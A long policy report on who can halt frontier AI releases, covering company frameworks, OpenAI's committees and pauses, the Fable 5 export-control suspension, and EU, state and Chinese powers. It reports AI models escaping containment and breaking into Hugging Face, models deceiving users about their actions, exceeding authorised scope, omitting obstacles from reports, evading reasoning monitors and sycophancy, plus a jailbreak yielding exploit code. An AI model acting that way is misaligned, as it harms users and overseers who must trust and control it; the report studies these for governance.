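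Developers should have to tell the regulator about an objection early enough for it to act before the launch. Boeing had no duty to tell the FAA about its test pilot's slow reaction, and the FAA approved the aircraft without knowing. Developers should therefore have to report the evidence behind an objection as well as the objection itself. They should also have to report the signer's dismissal, resignation or transfer, as EU law already requires when a manufacturer unexpectedly replaces its Qualified Person. An objection should stay in force until the new signer has reviewed the same evidence and withdrawn the objection in writing. Otherwise a company could get around a veto by replacing the signer.

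## Who can stop a release inside an AI company

AI companies differ in whether anyone inside can stop a release that the chief executive wants. At OpenAI, a committee of the board has that power on paper. The other leading developers mostly leave the decision with executives, and outsiders can rarely see who objected or what happened next.

### The published rules of six companies

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that three early frameworks all had conditions for halting development and release. On accountability, the companies promised only to explore ideas such as oversight by their boards or by outsiders.

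| Company and document | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Written criteria | Can the company change the rules alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025, under revision) | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee | "High" and "Critical" capability levels, each with required safeguards | Yes |
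| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Staff who assess the risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | Capability thresholds, but no general promise to pause | Yes, if its board agrees |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Staff who write the safety case | A governance body inside Google | Not specified | Critical capability levels | Yes |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Research and product teams | A leadership team | Not specified | Whether the model would uniquely enable a listed catastrophe | Yes |
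| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified | Risk must be medium or lower after safeguards | Yes |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Scores on named tests | Yes |

Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to pausing if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and would now hold back only if it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argues that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. That may be true, but the new rule gives the least protection in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

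Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest match in the table to a Qualified Person, because a named individual shares in the decision. But Jared Kaplan, who took the job in 2024, is a senior insider who co-founded the company and owns part of it. The board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint most of its directors.

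At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches one of the listed capability levels cannot go on general release until a governance body judges its safety case adequate. These bodies, which include the AGI Safety Council, have formal authority over releases, but their members work for Google. Microsoft's executives decide after reading a recommendation that must argue, among other things, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so nobody in the company can overrule him for long. xAI has published numerical limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information on subjects like biological weapons, but names nobody who must approve a launch.

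All six companies can rewrite their own rules. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow the framework they publish. They can still weaken it, but they must publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy the California law and the EU's code of practice for AI. Under this framework, the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless added safeguards reduce the risk enough. It covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework covers much larger disasters, with thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable under both.

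### The path through OpenAI

At OpenAI, a launch decision starts with two reports, one on what the model can do and the other on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both. According to OpenAI's April 2025 update to its rules, the group then judges the remaining risk and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

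OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets leadership "approve or reject" the advisory group's recommendations, so the group cannot veto a launch. It does have some influence over what counts as dangerous, because it approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm.

The Safety and Security Committee has more power, but when OpenAI created it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four leaders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, so he would have been advising the board on his own launches. That September it became an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science, as OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the committee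 as having "authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

The authority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its restructuring plan. Delaware's attorney general listed among the terms that the committee could require safeguards and even halt a release that met the company's own risk thresholds. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. OpenAI would find it much harder to drop a commitment to two attorneys general than to edit its own framework.

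So the committee can veto a launch but doesn't have release authority, because a model can launch without its signature. If the directors never hear about a problem, as happened to NASA's senior officials before the Challenger launch, the model is released by default. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that his committee could ask to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped one.

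OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the company's tightened release process. A model starts in a closed research environment, moves to use by OpenAI's staff, and then goes to outside customers. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move. But it writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee, which does not guarantee that a disputed decision will reach either body.

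OpenAI can also loosen the conditions that the reviewers apply. In April 2025 it dropped a rule against releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. It also said it might release a "critical"-risk model if a competitor had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025).

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, the company concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level. It paused many of the related projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. It also began rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, OpenAI was selling a model that it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. It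 may have built good safeguards by then, but OpenAI itself judged how dangerous the model was, wrote the standard for the safeguards and decided that they met it.

### Signatures before training

A launch veto cannot prevent damage that happens during training. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for approving training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for completing tasks successfully.

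OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run on a frontier model, because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

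The guidelines' technical advice covers alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), containment and monitoring. For example, a developer should stop a run if the model recognises too often that it is being tested, because its good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. The developer should store records of the model's actions where neither people nor the model can edit them. A monitoring system should be able to alert someone on call and pause the run automatically.

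The guidelines also list approvals by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and ask for written dissents. In the newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues for many such veto points, and would add the board and ordinary technical staff so that the vetoes don't all sit at one level of management.

More signers make it more likely that someone will stop a dangerous run. If three signers judge independently and each would object to a dangerous run half the time, at least one will object 87.5 percent of the time. But if each also wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe runs, together they will block about 27 percent of them. The 87.5 percent figure is too high if all three read the same summary, have the same boss and want the same model to succeed. Adding a signer from a different part of the company, as Mowshowitz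 suggests, would help more than adding another executive.

The guidelines could give the head of safety a veto over training only if all three approvals are required and the chief executive can't overrule a refusal. OpenAI presented them as early thinking that it expected to change, and said it was still working on a framework to put them into practice.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said teams could not continue their runs until the runs met new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

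The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when a model in training used a badly configured part of the network to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on OpenAI's November account. It cut the models off from the internet before resuming. It also built a "control room" that can stop a research project's further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each project building its own way to shut down.

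Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop expensive work for safety reasons, but much weaker evidence that anyone can force it to, because in each case the company announced the pause as its own choice. A case in which a committee blocked a launch that the chief executive wanted would be better evidence of an internal veto, but no company has described one.

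A company that pauses alone also loses customers and time. In a blog post on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each limit. The company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. Without enforcement, the most cautious company would still bear most of the losses.

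### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and telling them what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

According to the Wall Street Journal's interview with Jain, quoted by Mowshowitz, the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off, because a model that stops to ask too often can seem lazy, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than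 earlier models. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

News reports attribute the decision to OpenAI and the explanation to Jain. Nobody has said publicly whether the advisory group recommended it, whether the board's committee took part, or whether anyone argued for launching. Altman said on television that it was a normal business decision, made because the model wouldn't have been good for users. If so, GPT-6.1 Astra may be a case of ordinary quality control in which no one needed a veto.

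Outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the published rules either. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It sets no pass mark for honesty with users or for staying within a task. Jain's team apparently had a standard, but outsiders couldn't check how far the model fell short of it.

No published criterion explains why GPT-6.1 Astra failed and its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed. OpenAI released the replacement on 17 November, nearly two months after it dropped the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work,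 was better at evading some checks on its written reasoning, and showed more signs of noticing that it was being tested. The first weakness sounds related to one of the reasons for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, though the new model may well have been safer overall.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. Companies have strong financial reasons to offer the best model on the market, and after the announcement some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Competitors that are behind have even more reason to ignore a warning. Jackson also points to OpenAI's repeated failures to contain its models and to tell outsiders promptly when models escaped. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

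David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, takes the opposite view, that AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves. They do know their models best, and a government that had to approve every release would sometimes block good ones. But Jackson's argument lets companies keep their own power to say no. Under a system of government approval, OpenAI could still have dropped the model, but if it had decided to launch, the government could have refused.

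### Cases in which a company went around its safety staff

OpenAI and Microsoft used to have a joint safety board meant to review important releases of their most powerful models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed this, then confirmed to The New York Times in 2024 that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Although the tests were small, the board was supposed to decide whether they were acceptable.

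According to a 2025 Wall Street Journal account, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, didn't need to go to the joint board. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he denied saying this. The story comes from people involved in Altman's brief removal as chief executive in 2023, who had reasons to stress his faults.

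In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, even when they described harmful plans. Some of its expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the test scores and the trials with users looked good. The testers had nothing like Thiokol's power to stop a shuttle launch, and they had no measurements to weigh against the good scores. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, admitted that launching had been the wrong call, and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch in future.

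In 2026, OpenAI also fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information with an outside group. We can't tell from this whether the firings were justified, but even if they were, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

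### The White House Accord and the embedded assessors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a board committee to oversee them and an external auditor to check them. The controls and the committee can stop a launch if the company gives them that power, but the auditor can only report. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement, according to the Associated Press. The Accord is voluntary, so that person would have no legal power under it.

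Outside assessors who work within the company could make the auditing much more effective. Anthropic pledged in September to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it linked the agreements to the Accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The assessors can see some of the material that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

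| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
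| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors have far less access than an employee. Mowshowitz points out that they can't read Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

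Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not neutral, but the limits it describes come largely from the companies' own announcements. In October METR had written that outside researchers would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

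Some of the limits are reasonable, since these are pilot projects and a developer can't let every visitor copy its training code. But Mikita Balesni, one of the fired researchers, was puzzled that assessors had to negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised much more. METR's earlier work on the Hugging Face breach shows how much time matters. Its two investigators and a third from another nonprofit had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, but found that the agents were often wrong or missed key details.

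None of the announced terms lets an assessor stop a training run or a release. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, and will then learn how OpenAI uses test results in its release decisions. If Transluce found a serious problem the day before a launch, it could warn OpenAI's staff, but OpenAI could launch anyway.

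## How governments can stop an AI release

Governments can sometimes block an AI launch, although the outside assessors who now work inside AI companies can't. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after releasing them. It had to use export law because no federal statute gives an official the job of approving AI models. The European Union and China have powers written for AI, and members of Congress have proposed several more.

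### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that could help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending software against attack.

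Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbroken model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that Jassy mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. According to Politico, as relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If Nolan is right, the government learned about the jailbreak almost by accident.

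The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, and argued that the problem was narrow and that they had misunderstood it. A White House official later described "begging them for hours" to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic said there was no begging, only a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat.

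A letter from the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two of its models without a licence, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

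The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for Mythos 5 and let more than 100 American institutions use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

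The government has not published its reasons for lifting the order, but Lutnick posted that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). His letter to the company, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, lists Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (LB.ua, 2026, *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic*).

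These are mostly promises about how Anthropic will behave, and they don't set a standard for other developers' safeguards. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that other officials had found inadequate.

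### The administration's case and its critics

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has given the fullest defence of the order. He said a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government showed officials a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, the company refused, and export controls were the last resort. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, had reviewed Amazon's findings and seen enough evidence of a serious vulnerability.

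Officials may also have worried that a group linked to China was already using the jailbreak. Semafor reported that they suspected this, though it was unclear on what evidence, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Anthropic replied that it blocks access from inside China and that the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company.

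The case for acting quickly doesn't depend on that suspicion. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Anthropic could switch its models back on, but nobody could undo a cyberattack. The FAA did the opposite after the first 737 MAX crash and let the plane keep flying. The Commerce Department can also point out that it settled the matter in under three weeks.

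Critics reply that there was little danger to stop. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including some from its competitors, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a lot to gain from this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, also thought the behaviour looked like ordinary defensive work, according to *Anthropic and White House Clash Over Fable 5 Restrictions* in the newsletter The Coffman Chronicle. If they are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have used another model the next day.

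The government did not treat other companies' models the same way. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) asks whether officials would have issued a similar order after a similar call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the order. None of this proves that officials acted out of hostility, but without a written standard the public can't rule it out.

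Sexton also notes that Amazon's warning went to officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. Anthropic says the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute were among those who spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. So the officials who first had to judge the jailbreak were not those who knew the safeguards best. The FAA had a similar split in knowledge during its review of the 737 MAX.

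### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis for the order was plausible but untested. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately makes a particular export subject to a licence. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

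Fable's users sent questions to a model whose weights stayed on servers, which makes it difficult to treat their access as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that export regulators have usually looked for the transfer of something concrete, such as source code, and have treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in listed countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

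The department could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reverse-engineer it. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it.

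The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it. Such suits face an unusual obstacle because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most ordinary court review of agency action. A drug company gets a hearing after an emergency suspension, but Anthropic got its models back by negotiating in private.

### The executive order on voluntary testing

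Ten days before the Fable letter, President Trump signed an executive order that appeared to rule out this kind of control (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). He had shelved a nearly identical version in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, they can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the government can help select those partners. The shelved draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security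 Executive Order* (2026).

The order gives the government time to test a model but no power to refuse it, so a developer could receive bad test results on day 29 and still launch on day 31. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. But another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department kept its export powers and could use them against a developer that had volunteered for testing.

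Officials also had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme, so there was no agreed procedure when Amazon's warning arrived in June. Keeping the tests secret makes some sense, because published hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass them. But secrecy means developers can't check for themselves whether their models would pass.

The government used the same power informally with OpenAI. It asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. The request wasn't an order, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and on 26 June it released the model on those terms. OpenAI didn't want this to become the normal process. Sam Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but objected to "the government picking the customers".

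The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a licensing system in disguise. It opposes drug-style approval for AI but considers the informal version worse in some respects, because an agency set up by Congress must at least give public reasons and allow appeals. The argument is strong, since a developer in June couldn't find out what it had to prove and had no independent official to ask for a second opinion.

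### Powers in Europe, the states and China

Some governments have laws written specifically for AI, though few of these laws let anyone stop a launch.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence required | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used on Fable | An official judges that an export needs a licence | Commerce Department | No published standard for AI models | Very limited |
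| EU AI Act | A breach of the rules, or a serious risk from a model on the EU market | European Commission | An evaluation, for orders to reduce a risk; a looser test for withdrawal | EU courts |
| California and New York laws | A breach of the duties to publish and report | The state attorney general sues and a court decides | Proof of the breach | State courts; the penalty is a fine, not a halt |
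| China's generative AI rules | The planned launch of a public service that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | A security assessment with numerical pass marks | None in the rules themselves |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

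If the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand documents and then evaluate the model itself or through outside experts. A panel of independent scientists can also send it a formal alert. The Commission may hold talks with the developer and can make any resulting promises legally binding. It can require the developer to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

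Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market if it finds this "necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the act mentions serious concern only as a condition for a milder measure. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. The model stays off the market during the case unless the judges suspend the decision.

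The EU therefore has a veto that takes effect after release, with a decent appeal process. The veto works badly against models with open weights and mostly doesn't cover models that a developer uses only for its own research. It also can't give Europeans access to a model. In June, European officials were frustrated to find that the availability of Mythos and Fable depended on Washington.

American states have avoided giving anyone a veto. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish and report on each new frontier model when they launch it. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney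 general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has adopted a framework similar to California's.

California and New York both considered stronger laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the final version of the law dropped it. Under the laws that remain, a state can punish a developer for hiding a danger or ignoring its own framework, but it can't keep a model off the market if the developer describes the danger honestly.

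The Carnegie report defends disclosure as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to rules that may not work, though it doesn't treat California's law as the final step in regulation. This approach is sensible for dangers that build up slowly but much less useful for a single release that can't be undone.

China's government comes closest to having the power to approve or block AI releases. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file it with the authorities. In practice, the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews the file and tests the service before the national office decides. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. Companies that only use a model internally are exempt.

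The current standard for the test, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups, covering banned political content, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The company writes at least 2,000 questions that address all 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable, as judged separately by human reviewers, keyword searches and a classifier.

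The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. The last requirement is a good idea, because without it a company could pass with a model that refuses almost everything.

The pass marks are less precise than they look. A service that would refuse only 94 percent of the questions it should refuse ought to fail, but it would still pass more than a quarter of the time on a random sample of 300. If the company could quietly draw a second sample after failing the first, its overall chance of passing would be almost half. A regulator can reduce this problem by drawing the questions itself.

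A 95 percent refusal rate would also be far too low for the most dangerous requests, since someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could keep rewording the question. China's standard mainly tests what a service says to ordinary users. It does much less to test whether a model could help with a weapon, hack into other systems or escape its developer's control, the dangers American lawmakers have concentrated on.

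### Proposals for an emergency power

On 23 July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. According to Sexton's memo, the bill would have private firms called independent verification organisations check AI companies' safety claims. A firm that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, even during its development.

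This would give the Fable power a defined trigger and trained verifiers in place of a phone call from an investor. But the verifiers would depend on fees from the companies they check, and the same political appointee would still make the final decision. Sexton's main objection is that nobody, public or private, would have to decide before a launch whether the model should be released. If the verifier missed the danger, or the secretary did nothing, the release would go ahead. A developer could also publish a model's weights during the 72 hours before the secretary had to hear about it.

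Anthropic has given lawmakers its own draft bill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, which draws on Politico, reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI that had escaped human control. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access.

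The casualty and damage figures are useful because they show how large a disaster the law is meant to prevent. But the word "imminently" could make them much less useful, because a model that makes it easier to build a biological weapon may not kill anyone for a year or two, while someone obtains the materials and learns to use them. NRC staff had this problem at Davis-Besse, when they considered only the next few weeks. The law would protect people better if it put the burden of proof on the developer.

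Days before the Fable letter, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. The June order would probably have failed the test in his company's later bill, because Amazon's jailbreak had produced one demonstration exploit and, even on Sacks's account, it would have been hard to show that 50 deaths or injuries were imminent.

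*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes stronger limits on the emergency power and a wider power to back it up. Named senior officials could immediately stop a model's development, internal use or release, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. The order would then stay in force until the court made a quick decision, and the court could uphold it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

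Under that rule, the Fable order would have expired on the afternoon of Monday 15 June unless the Commerce Department had gone to court. Officials would have had to show a judge more than the verbal evidence that Anthropic says it received. They might have been able to, since the National Security Agency had reviewed the report, but someone outside the administration would have checked their evidence.

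ARI wants officials to need this emergency power rarely. Under its proposal, every large developer would have to meet federal safety standards that can rise but never fall, and write down in advance when it would stop. If the government and the developer disagreed over whether a safeguard was good enough, the developer would have to halt until they settled it. The government would therefore have to justify emergency orders, but the developer would have to justify its safeguards the rest of the time, which is better than making officials prove danger in every case. ARI's proposal also covers internal use, as does the draft SAFE AI Act.

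The ARI and Sexton proposals would both require many more government experts. Without them, officials would still depend on the companies to tell them what a model can do. CAISI has a budget of about $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. The voluntary White House Accord of September gives the government neither the power to stop a release nor the staff to use it.

### The gap in Britain's plans

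British officials have expertise in AI but no power to stop a launch. The Commons business committee heard in October 2026 that the AI Security Institute can only warn a developer, which then decides for itself whether to act on the warning.

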